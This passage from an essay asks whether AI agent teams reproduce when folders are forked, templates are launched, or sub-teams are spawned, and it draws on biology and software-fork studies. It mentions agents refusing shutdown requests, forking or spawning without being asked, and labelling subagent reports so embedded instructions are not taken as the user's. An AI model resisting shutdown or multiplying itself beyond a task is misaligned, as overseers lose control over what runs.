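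Other products define forks similarly. In Moltis' *session branching*, a forked session inherits the messages up to a chosen point and the choice of model, but not the original's separate working copy of the files or its sandbox settings, which limit what the agent can access. A Moltis agent can also fork its own session without a person asking. Agent Client Protocol's *session fork* (2025), a proposed standard for use across products, also treats a fork as a new session with its own ID. Anthropic's tools inspired the proposal, so the similarity between them is partly due to copying.

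However, a session holds only one agent's conversation, so forking it does not copy the whole team. Suppose the invoice team runs in Claude Code with the planner as its main agent. When a developer reopens a saved session, Claude Code does not by default bring back the other agents. Anthropic notes that the main agent may try to message teammates that no longer exist, and advises telling it to start new ones. Forking a saved session works by reopening it, so the result is a second planner with a month of conversation but without the other three agents. Their conversations were never part of the planner's, apart from the messages they sent to it.

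| Part of the invoice team | File fork | Fork of the planner's saved session |
|---|---|---|
| Role pages, rules and notes file | Copied, if they are in the folder | Shared with the original, unless the developer copies the folder too |
| Planner's conversation | Not copied | Copied |
| Other agents' conversations | Not copied | Not copied |
| Model | Not copied, though the files may name one | Not copied; both planners use the provider's |
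| Accounts | Not copied | Same developer's account |
| Running agents | None until someone launches the team | A new planner, which has to start the rest |

### Which forks are offspring

An unlaunched file fork fails the first of the four test questions because there is no new team. Once someone launches it, it can pass all four, as the delivery team did. The new team inherits only a few pages of text from the old one. If the developer changes one line of the reviewer's page before the launch, the change can affect every review the new team carries out, much as a mutation in a fertilised egg can affect the whole body.

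Whether a session fork counts as reproduction depends largely on what happens to the original. Many developers use `/branch` to try another approach and never return to the old conversation. This is replacement, because there is still only one team, and the saved original is more like an old draft than a parent. If the developer runs both conversations, with separate copies of the files, the number of teams can grow, but the planner's copy still needs its three colleagues before it is part of a team.

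The session fork passes on more than a file fork does, including things nobody wrote down. Suppose the planner wrongly decided that a fault with dates comes from the printing code. Its fork starts with the same mistaken belief, and would have started with a different one had the planner decided otherwise. A team launched from the files would have to investigate the fault afresh, and might find the real cause. So by Millikan's question, the fork has inherited a great deal from the original planner. Most of this is one member's experience, but the planner's conversation also shows how the team divided its work, and the new team may well continue in the same way.

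A developer could copy all four conversations, the files, the notes and the task list. This would transmit the most, but it would score lowest on Godfrey-Smith's bottleneck scale because the new team would start fully developed and in the middle of a job. I would still count the new team as offspring, since the two teams can multiply and diverge. This also differs from a buffalo herd splitting, because each team has a complete set of members and each half of the herd gets only some. But copying everything is a less clear case of reproduction than simply launching a team from copied files, even though the launch passes on much less.

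### Whether only the text reproduces

A simpler way to describe a file fork is that the text has reproduced, because it has been copied, and a running team is just what the text produces when someone launches it. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) recounts this view's long history in biology. G. C. Williams outlined a version of it in 1966, and Richard Dawkins extended it in 1976, arguing that in sexual species natural selection acts on genes, because only genes last long enough as copies, while organisms and groups come and go. By that standard a running agent team hardly lasts at all, while its configuration can stay the same through hundreds of launches.

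Critics such as Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection cannot "see" a single gene, because it is the whole animal that gets eaten or finds a mate. The philosopher David Hull thought the two sides were talking about different roles. A replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor deals with its environment as a unit, in a way that makes some replicators spread more than others. When moths in polluted areas evolved darker wings, the genes were the replicators and the moths were the interactors. For agent teams, the configuration would be the replicator. The running team would be the interactor, because the quality of its work leads people to copy or abandon the configuration.

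Scholars of business have had the same argument about firms. In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hannan and John Freeman developed organizational ecology, which explains the mix of firms in an industry mainly by which kinds are founded and which fail, because they thought existing firms have difficulty changing. In 2009, the philosophers Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz objected that the theory does not describe Darwinian evolution. They argued that it groups firms by shared form, whereas members of an evolving population must be connected by descent and other real relations, and that it does not explain inheritance. They concluded that populations of organizations "do not have what it takes to participate in evolutionary processes".

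In *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz’s Critique*, Dollimore (2013) accepts their criticism of grouping by form but not their conclusion. She thinks organizational ecology is an incomplete Darwinian theory, and that Hull's distinction can complete it as long as one specifies how knowledge passes between firms. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen had developed a view of this kind, in which firms are interactors and their routines, or established ways of doing things, are replicators.

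Reydon and Scholz's objection is a useful warning about agent teams, because teams with the same four roles can become more common without any of them having offspring. But forking a team's files supplies the inheritance that organizational ecology lacked, and this inheritance is easier to see than in firms because one can compare the original and forked folders line by line.

A team can still have offspring even if the text of its configuration is what gets copied. Dogs have puppies even though DNA carries most of what the puppies inherit. Calling a dog an interactor describes its role in selection and leaves open whether it is also a parent. Godfrey-Smith thinks that talk of which thing "ultimately benefits" from selection is mostly metaphor. There are facts about what got copied and what affected the copying, but no further fact about which thing ultimately benefited. So when people fork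 a successful configuration, there is no need to decide whether the text or the team is the ultimate beneficiary.

He also argues that evolution does not need replicators. In a sexual species, each animal's combination of genes occurs once and breaks up in the next generation, so a parent can pass on its advantages without making anything like a copy of itself. He allows that in some possible cases no unit persists in the way that Dawkins and Hull require. The machinery that cells use to copy DNA must also have evolved from something cruder, so if evolution required replicators, and replicators required such machinery, evolution could never have begun. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave reach a similar conclusion about the origin of life. They hold that networks of molecules that helped to make one another were undergoing selection before there were genes, and so Hull's distinction is sufficient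 for Darwinian evolution but not necessary.

Something similar could happen with teams. Suppose that everyone who forks the invoice team's folder rewrites every page in their own words before launching it, so no text survives more than one generation. If teams with a strict reviewer still tend to produce teams with a strict reviewer, and people copy such teams more often, strict reviewing will spread. The teams then count as parents, and no lasting text could explain the spread.

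Two features of agent teams make the text-only view harder to hold than its counterpart in biology. First, running teams rewrite their own text. Dollimore calls firms Lamarckian when they adapt and then reproduce their new form, after the idea that organisms pass on changes they acquire during life. The invoice team's notes file works like this, since the delivery team started with what the invoice team had learned in a month. Second, a saved session is also text. If only text reproduces, that text has to include the planner's whole conversation. The conversation and files are most of what distinguishes one running team from another, so the claim no longer separates a recipe from the thing made with it.

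The view that a fork only copies text is right about forks that nobody launches. If fifty people fork the invoice team's folder and two of them launch it, the configuration has fifty copies but the team has at most two offspring, which is a good reason to count copies and offspring separately.

### When a fork becomes a separate line

A launched fork may remain closely tied to its original. A developer might fork the invoice team's folder to improve the tester's page, run a trial team from it, send the improvement back and delete the copy. The trial team was a new team while it ran, but it did not start its own line, and only the change to the original lasted. If the developer instead keeps the fork and never exchanges anything with the original again, there are two lines. Most of the difficult cases fall between these, where changes still pass in one direction or both.

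The best evidence on how often each happens comes from ordinary software. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, distinguish social forks, which people make to contribute to the original or just to keep a copy, from hard forks, which split off a separate line of development. GitHub labels both simply as forks. To find the hard forks among 47 million forks, they first looked for signs of independence, such as a changed name, at least 100 changes of the fork's own, or more than a year of activity, and found 63,314 candidates. They then removed course assignments, forks that had sent back 30% or more of their changes, and forks with fewer than three stars, which GitHub users give to show interest. That left 15,306 hard forks. When they checked 300 of these by hand, 14 appeared not to be hard forks.

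That is about one hard fork for every 3,000 forks on GitHub. The true share is probably higher, because the filters discard independent forks that nobody else noticed. Even so, most forks on GitHub had no activity after the copying. Counting every fork as a descendant would give popular projects very large numbers of descendants, most of which were only ever stored copies.

Zhou and colleagues also followed what became of each hard fork and its original:

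| Outcome | Hard forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fork outlived an original that was active when it began | 7,280 | 47.6% |
| Fork of an active original did not outlive it | 6,251 | 40.8% |
| Fork and original both stayed active | 723 | 4.7% |
| Fork revived a dead project | 632 | 4.1% |
| Fork of a dead project soon stopped | 420 | 2.7% |

Two active lines from one ancestor are therefore rare, and a fork is much more likely to replace its original or to stop before it does. Many forks that seemed to add a second line eventually replaced the first. These forks still count as reproduction, since a parent can die before its offspring, but the number of forks is a poor guide to how many lines will exist a few years later. The data end in 2019, and some of the younger forks active then will have stopped since.

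Of the 14,254 hard forks whose original was active when they began, 11,777 never exchanged a change with it. Another 922 sent at least one change back, and the rest only took changes. The filters removed forks that sent back a large part of their work, so these figures understate how often forks in general merge back. They do suggest that forks seldom merge back once they have diverged.

The researchers' interviews with 18 maintainers also show why intentions are a poor guide. More than half had started with a social fork, meaning to contribute, and developed their forks separately only when the original's maintainers did not answer or rejected their changes. Several intended to merge back one day but had no plans to do so. One maintainer had made over 1,500 changes that the original lacked and still said "I would not consider it independent", because the fork relied on the original's steady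 improvements. Its own changes make this fork a separate line, but the improvements it takes in also make it partly an extension of the original. That balance can shift without anyone making a decision.

Agent teams may not show the same percentages. Their configurations are short, so merging changes may be easier, but rewriting one from scratch is easier too, which leaves less reason to keep exchanging changes with the original. Galster and colleagues left forks out of their sample, so their figures show which files a fork would copy but not what happens to the copy afterwards. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020), which compared definitions of a fork, found that GitHub's links also miss copies people make without the fork button.

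The GitHub figures are also hard to apply to agent teams because they measure changes to text. Such a study would count a fork of the invoice team's folder as inactive if no one had edited it since it was copied, even if its owner launched a team from it every morning. Another fork might have hundreds of edits though no one had ever launched a team from it.

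## Launching many teams from one template

Someone who launches a team every morning from a fork that nobody edits is using the fork as a template. A developer with many programs to maintain could start a hundred teams from one template in a day. How those teams are related depends on whether anything they do can change the template.

### What a template contains

PantheonOS, a system for running agent teams, keeps each template as a single text file. PantheonOS's *Team Templates* sets out the format. The file must have a name for the team and a list of agents, and each agent must have a name and instructions. The developer can also choose a model for each agent, give it tools and connect it to outside services. One more optional line sets how the agents work together, and it has four possible values:

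- `pantheon`, the default, puts an orchestrator agent in charge of handing out the work.
- `swarm` lets agents pass work to one another, and an agent's entry can list the colleagues it may hand over to.
- `sequential` makes the agents work in a fixed order.
- `moa`, short for "mixture of agents", has several agents work on a task and another agent combine their answers.

One of the examples is a software team with a planner, a developer and a reviewer, defined in a file of fewer than 40 lines. Each agent has two or three short sentences of instructions, such as "Break down tasks into steps" for the planner. The developer can edit files and run programs, the reviewer can only work with files, and the planner has no tools. Replacing `pantheon` with `sequential` would change how the team behaves but leave all three agents' entries as they are, which makes that line a trait of the team rather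 than of any member.

Most of the invoice team's design would fit this format. Its developer could choose `swarm` and list the coder as the only agent the tester may hand work to. But the format has no field for how a team keeps notes, so the rule about the shared notes file would have to go into each agent's instructions.

### From the file to a finished team

Launching a PantheonOS team takes either one command that includes the template's name or two lines of Python. One line loads the template and the other gives the team a request. Neither line refers to any earlier team.

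Claude Code starts its teams differently, but Anthropic describes what happens next in more detail. A lock on the shared task list prevents two agents from claiming the same job. To end an agent's session, the lead agent asks it to shut down, and the agent can refuse with an explanation. When the lead's session ends, Claude Code keeps the task list in case someone resumes the session.

Two launches from the same files can produce different teams. The lead decides how many agents to start unless the developer specifies a number. The effect of a role page also depends on where the new agent runs. If it runs inside the lead's window, Claude Code adds the page to its standard instructions, but if it has a separate pane, the page replaces them. Plants grown from identical cuttings also differ with soil and light, and such differences are not evidence about descent.

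### Why the teams are siblings

Suppose the developer launches invoice teams for a hundred shops from one unchanged template. The first team learns that one of its customers needs dates in an unusual format. The second team, launched an hour later, starts without this information. Even if the first team had rewritten every page in its own working folder, the second would still have started with the template's pages. No feature of the second team would have differed if the first had been different, so the first is not its parent. But if the developer had changed a line of the template, both teams would have started with the change, so they are siblings with a common source.

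Whether teams launched from one template have a parent depends on where the template came from. If the developer wrote it from scratch, no earlier team is their parent. If the developer made it by saving the folder of a team that had worked for a month, and then launched a hundred teams from it, the saved team has a hundred offspring. Launching another hundred next year would give it more offspring but no grandchildren, because every team launched from the template belongs to the same generation.

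A template determines the form of every team launched from it, but an unchanged template is not their parent in the reproductive sense, because no running team ever gives rise to a template. Ferns show that a parent need not look like its offspring, but a fern's two forms belong to one life cycle because each eventually gives rise to the other.

### Teams that revise their own template

Some systems let running teams change what later teams start from. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta-Team, which does this for one team at a time. After each task, every agent keeps its own conversation and receives the result, and the team then revises itself in three stages.

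In their worked example, the team had to use a spreadsheet of books someone read in 2022 to work out which one the person read most slowly, in words per day. The spreadsheet gave the dates but not the word counts, so one agent looked those up online. For lesser-known books it found only estimates, which it passed on without saying they were estimates. The planner treated them as exact, and the team gave the wrong answer.

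In the first stage, each agent reviewed its own work and found no problems, since each had acted reasonably on what it knew. In the second, agents that had exchanged messages went back over them. The planner asked another agent about a suspiciously high word count and learned that it was an estimate, and the two recorded the problem. In the third, the planner collected suggestions from the team and added a rule to the instructions that every member reads. The rule requires agents to give a source and a confidence level for any value they look up, and to recheck doubtful values before using them in an important calculation. Before saving such changes, the system checks that the roles are consistent, the tools exist and the files are in the right format.

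Hao and colleagues tested this on six sets of difficult tasks, such as repairing software and answering research questions. The starting team averaged 56.1 out of 100, slightly below a single agent's 56.8. After revising itself, the team averaged 62.7, and the improvement was statistically reliable on six of the nine measures.

These experiments contain both kinds of launch. On one set of software repairs, the team worked through 20 tasks in turn, and each revised version replaced the one before, forming a chain in which no version had more than one successor. The researchers then froze the template and ran it three times on each of 76 new tasks. Those 228 runs could not change the template, so their teams were siblings. In a further test, the researchers repeated the whole process three times from the same starting team, producing three separate lines. The three lines scored about the same,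 but teams can do equally well with different rules.

### Which changes belong to the team

Meta-Team keeps all its lessons in one place, which becomes a problem when the tasks vary. *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from *Evolving Agent Teams*, found that Meta-Team did worse on its target tasks if it had first learned from other kinds of task. For example, a team that had learned to diagnose faults might have a rule that the file agent should report its findings so that the planner can finish. On a programming task, the same rule could make the team stop before it wrote any code.

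EvoTeam keeps a library of teams. Each entry describes the work the team suits, lists candidate agents, and sets rules for what one agent must tell another when handing over work. When a task arrives, a model looks for a suitable team in the library. If it finds one, a chairman agent picks the members needed. If not, another model puts together a provisional team from a common pool of agents, with no handover rules yet. After the task, separate reviews cover the team, the handovers and each agent. A provisional team enters the library only if the review finds its way of dividing the work reusable.

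| Level | EvoTeam revises | Meta-Team revises | Whose trait it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its skills and short additions to its instructions | The same | One agent's, and in EvoTeam the agent takes it to every team it joins |
| Interaction | Rules for handing work from one role to another | Agents' notes on colleagues they have worked with | The team's in EvoTeam, a pair's in Meta-Team |
| Team | The candidate list and the description | The candidate list and the rules everyone reads | The team's |

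Much of the improvement in later teams comes from revising individual agents. When Hao and colleagues switched off agent-level revision in Meta-Team, its score fell by 5.4 points on software repair and 7.9 on research questions. Switching off team-level revision lowered it by only 2.0 and 3.7 points. So if a new team does better than its predecessors, that may be mostly because its members inherited better instructions.

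EvoTeam gives better evidence that whole teams have traits worth inheriting. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, EvoTeam averaged 58.9 and Meta-Team 58.3 when each learned from one kind of task at a time. When they learned from a mixture, EvoTeam rose to 59.6 and Meta-Team fell to 55.6. On GAIA, a set of research questions, removing the handover rules lowered EvoTeam's score by 10 points, and also removing the separate teams lowered it by another 6. But on one set of programming tasks, EvoTeam did slightly better without the rules.

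The improvements are also mostly in the teams' written rules rather than the model. Teams that developed their rules with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 77 on GAIA when run with GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 78 for teams that used GPT-5.6-Luna throughout and 72 for the unrevised team.

EvoTeam's library grows, but none of its new teams is the offspring of a team already there. A revised team keeps its identity, so the revision changes an existing entry. A new team draws its members from the pool of agents and starts without rules, so it inherits its members' skills but no other team's way of working.

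### A hundred launches and one good rule

Suppose the invoice template has a flaw. The coder sometimes makes a small change after the tester has finished, and the reviewer accepts the work based on an outdated test report. Of 100 teams launched from the template, five notice this and adopt a rule that the reviewer accepts nothing until the tester has run the final version. The rule governs how two agents work together, so it is a trait of the team.

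If teams cannot change the template, the next 100 start with the same flaw. Each has about a one in twenty chance of noticing it, so about five will, though anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. After ten rounds, about 50 of the 1,000 teams will have noticed it, but the rule will be no more common than at the start, because the teams that notice the flaw have no influence on later ones, however well they do.

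Now suppose the developer copies the rule from one of the five teams into the template, and the next 100 teams all start with it. If the team it came from had written a stricter rule, all 100 would have started with the stricter one. The other four teams found the same rule but did not pass it on to any of the 100.

The next 100 teams are not the successful team's offspring, because only the rule came from it. If the successful team had also rewritten the planner's page, the next 100 would still have started with the old page. Similarly, a bacterium that picks up one gene from a neighbour does not become the neighbour's offspring. If the developer had instead made the successful team's whole folder the new template, that team would have had 100 offspring. This would be true even if the two templates were word for word the same, because the other pages would also have come from that team.

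| What enters the template | Next 100 teams that start with the rule | Offspring of the team that wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, though about 5 find it again | 0 |
| The rule alone | 100 | 0, though 100 teams have its rule |
| The team's whole folder | 100 | 100 |

An accepted edit to the template resembles a germ-line mutation, because most of what a launched team learns is lost when the team ends, and only what enters the template reaches later teams.

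The template differs from an animal's germ line in two ways. An animal's germ line is part of its body, whereas all 100 teams share one template that is part of none of them. A mutation in a liver cell also cannot move to an egg, but a rule that a team discovers at work can be added to the template if the developer or a reviewing agent approves it. Every team launched after that has the rule. If teams instead passed the rule to their own offspring, and those with the rule had 10% more offspring than the others, the rule would take about 62 generations to spread from 5% of teams to 95%.

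Bad edits spread just as fast. Cao, He and colleagues describe a run in which Meta-Team failed a task that involved emailing students. It then deleted 119 accumulated notes on how three of its agents should work and wrote three new ones, which applied to every later task. Given the same task, EvoTeam added one rule to one team and left the 198 rules of its other teams unchanged.

### The song and the singers

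Perhaps it was a mistake to look for parents among the teams. In *Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection*, the biologist W. Ford Doolittle and the philosopher Andrew Inkpen argue that natural selection can act on a pattern of interaction, whoever carries it out. They sum this up as "it's the song, not the singer", and have in mind cases such as an animal together with its microbes.

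Cows, for example, need microbes to digest grass, and a calf picks these up from its mother, other animals and its surroundings. A cow and its microbes, taken together, have too many parents for any of them to matter much. Yet the digestion of grass continues from one generation to the next, because microbes can live by performing its steps and evolve to do so. The process therefore recruits the organisms that carry it out. If one version of the process recruits them more reliably than another, it lasts longer and spreads further, even though no group of these organisms is the offspring of another group.

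When many teams are launched from one template, the pattern in which one agent writes, another tests and a third reviews stays the same while the agents that carry it out come and go. Developers can change the model too, and EvoTeam's rules still worked after such a change. Because many teams have testers, people have reason to write good testing tools and role pages for testers, which make the pattern easier to set up again. A successful pattern can spread through thousands of launches even if no running team ever creates another. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Dinah Davison and Richard Michod similarly attribute evolutionary success in human culture to sets of traditions that work together, such as those involved in hunting large game, and not to the social groups that practise them.

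Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, objects that this only moves the problem. Critics already say that the evolution of an animal and its microbes is best explained by the evolution of the parts, which do reproduce, and they can say the same of a large process and the smaller processes inside it. The objection applies to agent teams because the writing, testing and reviewing pattern recurs when people copy or reuse a file that describes it. One can trace the pattern's history through the file without treating the process as something that persists by itself. Treating the process that way is most useful where there is no such file, for instance when developers who have never seen one another's work repeatedly arrive at the same pattern.

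### Adaptation without parents

Papale keeps the idea that groups can be selected without reproducing, but applies it to populations rather than processes. The biologist Richard Lewontin says that evolution by natural selection requires variation, differences in success, and inheritance. Papale replaces inheritance from parents with "memory", which means that the present mix of types in a population depends on the earlier mix. Variation that affects success and memory are enough for a minimal kind of selection. For selection to build new adaptations, the population must also be able to maintain its numbers, by any process that makes new members.

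Papale illustrates this with a thought experiment by Mathieu Charbonneau. A machine makes bacteria, exposes them to harsh conditions, records which types do best, and uses those results to make the next batch. The bacteria improve from batch to batch, yet no bacterium in one batch is the parent of any in the next. A developer who launches 100 teams, compares their results and edits the template does much the same. By Papale's standard, the teams evolve by natural selection, although none of them has offspring. EvoTeam resembles another of Papale's examples, a model by Joan Roughgarden in which hosts and microbes return to common pools and recombine in each generation. EvoTeam's agents return to a pool with the skills they have learned and then join other teams.

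The reply on behalf of parents starts from Godfrey-Smith's point that selection can explain why an existing trait becomes common, and can also help explain where a complicated new trait came from. Selection helps produce new traits by making each intermediate step common, so the next improvement has more chances to occur in something that already has the earlier ones. This requires the earlier improvements to stay together. Suppose the reviewer in one invoice team reruns every test, so the tester has stopped doing a final run. In a second team, the tester does the final run and the reviewer does not. Both teams work. If a developer puts the first team's tester page and the second team's reviewer page into the template, nobody does the final run. An offspring of either team would have inherited both pages from the same team, so the final run would still get done.

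The reply is right that gradual improvement of a whole team depends on something that keeps its arrangements together, and Meta-Team's losses on mixed tasks also suggest this. But a stored record can do this without a parent. Charbonneau's machine could record complete designs, and EvoTeam keeps each team's rules together by storing them in one library entry. In biology, parents usually do this because animals have no file to go back to. A template can therefore improve over fifty versions even if none of the teams launched from it has had offspring.

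## Spawning sub-teams

Agents can start other agents while they work. "Parent" seems a more natural word here than for a developer's template, because the team itself makes the new agents. Whether it is the right word depends on what the team gives the new agents and what happens to them when the job is done.

### How an agent creates helpers

To start another agent, the model writes a request in a set format, and the software around it opens a new conversation. In Claude Code, the request includes a message describing the task and usually names a role page. Claude may make such a request unprompted if the task matches the description at the top of a role page. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, users normally have to ask for helpers, but according to OpenAI the model can create them unasked at the highest setting, Ultra. In March 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) noted that coding tools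 widely supported such helpers.

Anthropic calls the helpers subagents, and each one normally starts with an empty conversation. It receives its role page, the message from its maker, the project's general instructions and a short summary of recent changes to the files. It does not receive its maker's conversation or the files its maker has read. If the invoice team's planner has spent an hour tracing a fault to the printing code, a new helper will have this information only if the planner mentions it or has written it down somewhere the helper looks.

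OpenAI's Responses API, which programmers use to access its models, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, each helper gets a limited task and keeps its own conversation, but uses the same model and tools as the first agent, called the root.

Subagents in Claude Code communicate mostly with the agent that created them, though they can message one another if Claude has named them. If the developer has turned on agent teams, naming a subagent usually makes it a full member of a team, so Anthropic warns that a team can form without anyone asking for one. In the Responses API, agents can message other agents in the same run, give them more work or interrupt them.

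Tools vary a lot in how far they let helpers create their own helpers. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation, so a reviewer can start one checker for each problem it finds. The lowest layer doesn't get the tool for creating more. In an agent team, members can create ordinary subagents, but only the lead can add members. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the guide to its coding tool Codex, gave a default of one layer in mid-2026. OpenAI advised most developers to keep that default, because with more layers a broad instruction to delegate could lead to "repeated fan-out" and higher costs. The Responses API has no fixed limit on the number of layers or helpers, though only three helpers work at a time by default.

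A subagent in Claude Code finishes by sending a report to the agent that created it. Claude Code labels the report as coming from a subagent so that the main agent does not mistake any instructions in it for the user's. A subagent that has created others normally waits for their reports and sends back a single summary. Claude Code then keeps the subagent's conversation for 30 days by default, and the main agent can usually resume the subagent with everything it had learned.

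| | Claude Code subagents | Claude Code agent team | OpenAI's Responses API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives a helper its task | Its maker | The lead, or the shared task list | Its maker, or another agent later |
| Can helpers message one another? | Only if they have names | Yes | Yes |
| Can helpers create helpers? | Yes, to three layers by default | Ordinary subagents, but not team members | Yes, with no fixed limit on layers |
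| How many run at once | 20 by default | No fixed limit | 3 by default |
| Who combines the results | The maker | The lead | The root |

### Helpers as parts of their maker

Suppose the planner creates three helpers, and each reads a different part of the invoice program and reports back. Each has its own conversation, but they are not a team because they answer only to the planner. They also usually work on the planner's files. In OpenAI's Agents API, all the agents share one set of files, and OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide says that a new subagent does not get a new working environment. Claude Code can give a subagent its own copy of the project, but it automatically deletes the copy if the subagent has changed nothing.

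The helpers also do poorly on the other questions, except the one about inheritance. After they report, there are as many teams as before. Their instructions were mostly about single tasks, so little of what they received was a trait of the team. They did inherit a great deal, since by default they use their maker's model and follow the same project instructions. If the maker had been set up differently, they would have been too. But inheritance is not enough for reproduction. A liver cell, for example, inherits its DNA from the fertilised egg, but it is part of an animal, not a new animal.

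These helpers are not offspring, just as the leaves an oak grows each spring and drops in autumn are not young oaks. Their number doesn't change this. Claude Code has no limit on how many subagents a session can create in total, so a planner might create 500 in a week and still have no offspring.

Helpers can still affect later teams. A developer can give a role page a memory folder, and each new helper with that role starts with up to the first 200 lines of the notes kept there. If the folder is in the project, a fork copies it. A helper that ran for ten minutes can therefore affect teams descended from its maker's team, although no team descends from the helper.

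### Whether recursion is enough

One objection is that the planner could create a sub-team much more like itself, with its own planner, coder and tester, which can create sub-teams in turn. The Responses API allows such trees. It names each agent by its line of descent, so `/root/reviewer/tester` is a tester created by a reviewer that the root created. Everything from the reviewer down works like a smaller version of the whole tree. It has a specific maker, which it resembles more than a spore resembles a fern. This may already satisfy the requirement that offspring be of the same kind as their parents.

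A sub-team probably resembles its maker closely enough, but offspring also have to be new individuals. An oak branch is built much like an oak and grows branches of its own, yet people count one tree. Godfrey-Smith does treat the branches as separate evolutionary lines, but each branch makes its own pollen and ovules, and a sub-team that can only report to its maker has no equivalent. Its results go back to its maker, and its way of working ends with the run unless an agent or a person saves it.

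A record of who created whom also doesn't settle whether a team has reproduced. Some stretches of DNA mutate so often that biologists can use them to reconstruct the tree of cell divisions inside a single animal. The parents and offspring in that tree are cells, and the animal may never have had young. Similarly, names like `/root/reviewer/tester` record descent among agents, which can happen without the team reproducing.

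A better version of the objection uses Godfrey-Smith's strawberry plants, which can evolve while still joined by runners. Sub-teams could also evolve while still attached to the team that made them. Suppose the root gives two sub-teams different instructions, each passes its instructions on to sub-teams of its own, and the root gives more work to whichever line is doing better. After enough layers, most of the sub-teams would have the better instructions.

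That would be a kind of natural selection, and someone studying one very large run might reasonably count sub-teams as parents of other sub-teams. Claude Code's default settings would limit it, though. A sub-team needs one layer for its leader and another for its members, so the three layers allow only a sub-team and one more below it. The Responses API allows many more, but they all work on one request.

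If a strawberry's runner breaks, though, both plants can live, whereas a sub-team in these systems usually has no files or purpose apart from its maker's. Recursion makes it easier for a sub-team to become an offspring, because the sub-team can already do what its maker does, but something else has to make it independent.

### What would make a sub-team an offspring

The clearest sign that a sub-team is an offspring is that it could carry on without its maker. It doesn't have to outlive its maker, just as a child who dies before its parents is still their child. A trial team that a planner starts from a copied folder and shuts down after an afternoon can therefore be an offspring. Most sub-teams are not offspring, because they depend on their maker the whole time they run.

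Claude Code's agent teams cannot produce independent teams by themselves. Each session has exactly one team, which ends with the session, and a team member's background work stops when the lead's program stops. An agent could start a second Claude Code session from the command line, but that session could have a team only if it ran interactively, because Claude Code does not create team members in non-interactive mode.

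The sub-team also needs its own files and the right to change them without the maker's approval. Otherwise it cannot develop differently. A temporary copy of the project is not enough if all the changes go back into the original.

The sub-team must also get its organisation from its maker, a condition that is easier to overlook. Suppose the invoice team's planner asks a model to design a permanent team for answering customers' emails, and launches whatever the model suggests. The new team might last for years and have its own files, but it would have worked the same way if the invoice team had been organised differently. The invoice team made it but is not its parent, just as a spider is not the parent of its web. If the planner had copied the invoice team's rules for handing over work and keeping notes, and changed only the role pages, the email team would have inherited some of its maker's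 organisation, and the case for calling it an offspring would be much stronger.

Finally, a sub-team that cannot create teams can still be an offspring, just as a mule is the offspring of a horse and a donkey although it is almost always sterile. But if none of a team's offspring can create teams, and no person copies them, the line ends after one generation and its traits cannot spread through later generations.

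### Groups that split

A team could also divide, as Godfrey-Smith's buffalo herd does. Each half of the herd gets some of the animals, along with their habits. If the old herd was unusually large or spread out, the split does nothing to make the new herds that way. Little or nothing passes from herd to herd beyond what passes from buffalo to calf.

Honey bee colonies also divide, but the result is quite different. The workers raise new queens, and the old queen leaves with a large part of the workforce to start a nest elsewhere. One of her daughters takes over the old nest, with its comb and stored honey. Both colonies have a queen and workers, and the same division of labour. They are also likely to share traits of the whole colony. If the old colony was quick to sting because of the queen's genes, the swarm will keep producing workers like that. The colony left behind probably will too,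 though less reliably, since the daughter mates with drones from other colonies.

When a bee colony swarms, it is not obvious which of the two resulting colonies is the parent, because the swarm has the old queen and the other colony has the old home. This matters little for whether the colony has reproduced, as with a bacterium that divides.

Each new colony of the green alga *Volvox* grows from a single cell inside the old colony, rather than from the old colony splitting. *Varied solutions to multicellularity* (Day, Márquez-Zacarías and colleagues, 2022) describes how a cell in *Volvox* and its relatives grows large without dividing, then divides many times in quick succession. The new cells stay joined by tiny bridges, on average about 25 per cell. In *Volvox*, the old colony later releases the young ones. Each new colony receives only one cell's worth of living matter from the old one,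 yet it rebuilds the whole arrangement, including the division between cells that swim and cells that reproduce.

Agent teams could divide in similar ways. If twenty identical coders share a task list and then separate into two groups of ten, that is like a herd splitting. If a team divides so that each half has every role and its own copy of the rules and notes, that is more like a bee colony dividing. Launching a team from a copied folder is closest to *Volvox*, since the new team grows from a small start.

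Claude Code has no command for dividing a team, and its leadership rules would hinder a split. The main session stays the lead for as long as it lasts, and the developer cannot promote another member to replace it. Unlike a bee colony, which can swarm because its workers can raise a second queen, a Claude Code team cannot produce a second lead. Someone would have to start another session and set up the other half of the team there, which is closer to copying than to dividing.

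### One team, three endings

Suppose the invoice team's developer wants a new page layout and support for another country's tax rules. The planner creates a sub-team for each job, made up of a coder, a tester and a leader who plans and reviews the work. With the original four, there are now ten agents. This could end in three ways.

(a) Both sub-teams dissolve. Each finishes its job, its leader reports to the planner, and all six new agents stop. The invoice team has a better program and perhaps some new entries in its notes file, but it has no offspring.

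(b) The tax sub-team dissolves, but the layout sub-team becomes a standing team. The planner copies the invoice team's rules and notes into a new folder, and the layout agents continue from it in a separate session, taking requests from other parts of the company. The invoice team carries on. The layout team has three members instead of four, but its tester still sends failures to the coder, following a rule copied from the invoice team's folder. If the invoice team had used a different rule, the layout team would have too, so the invoice team has one offspring.

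(c) The whole group divides. The planner and the original coder join the layout sub-team, which takes over all domestic invoices. The original tester and reviewer join the tax sub-team, which handles the foreign ones. Each group of five has someone in every role, keeps a copy of the rules and notes, and stops sharing tasks with the other. Neither half is clearly the original, so the invoice team has ended and left two offspring.

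Small changes to the last ending would change the number of offspring. If the domestic group had kept the planner, the original folder and nearly all the customers, it would be more natural to say that the invoice team continued and had one offspring. If neither group had taken the rules, and each had worked out its own way of doing things, the case would be like the buffalo herd, with ten agents in two places and no offspring.

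| Ending | Agents the team created | Agents afterwards | Teams afterwards | Offspring count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Both sub-teams dissolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
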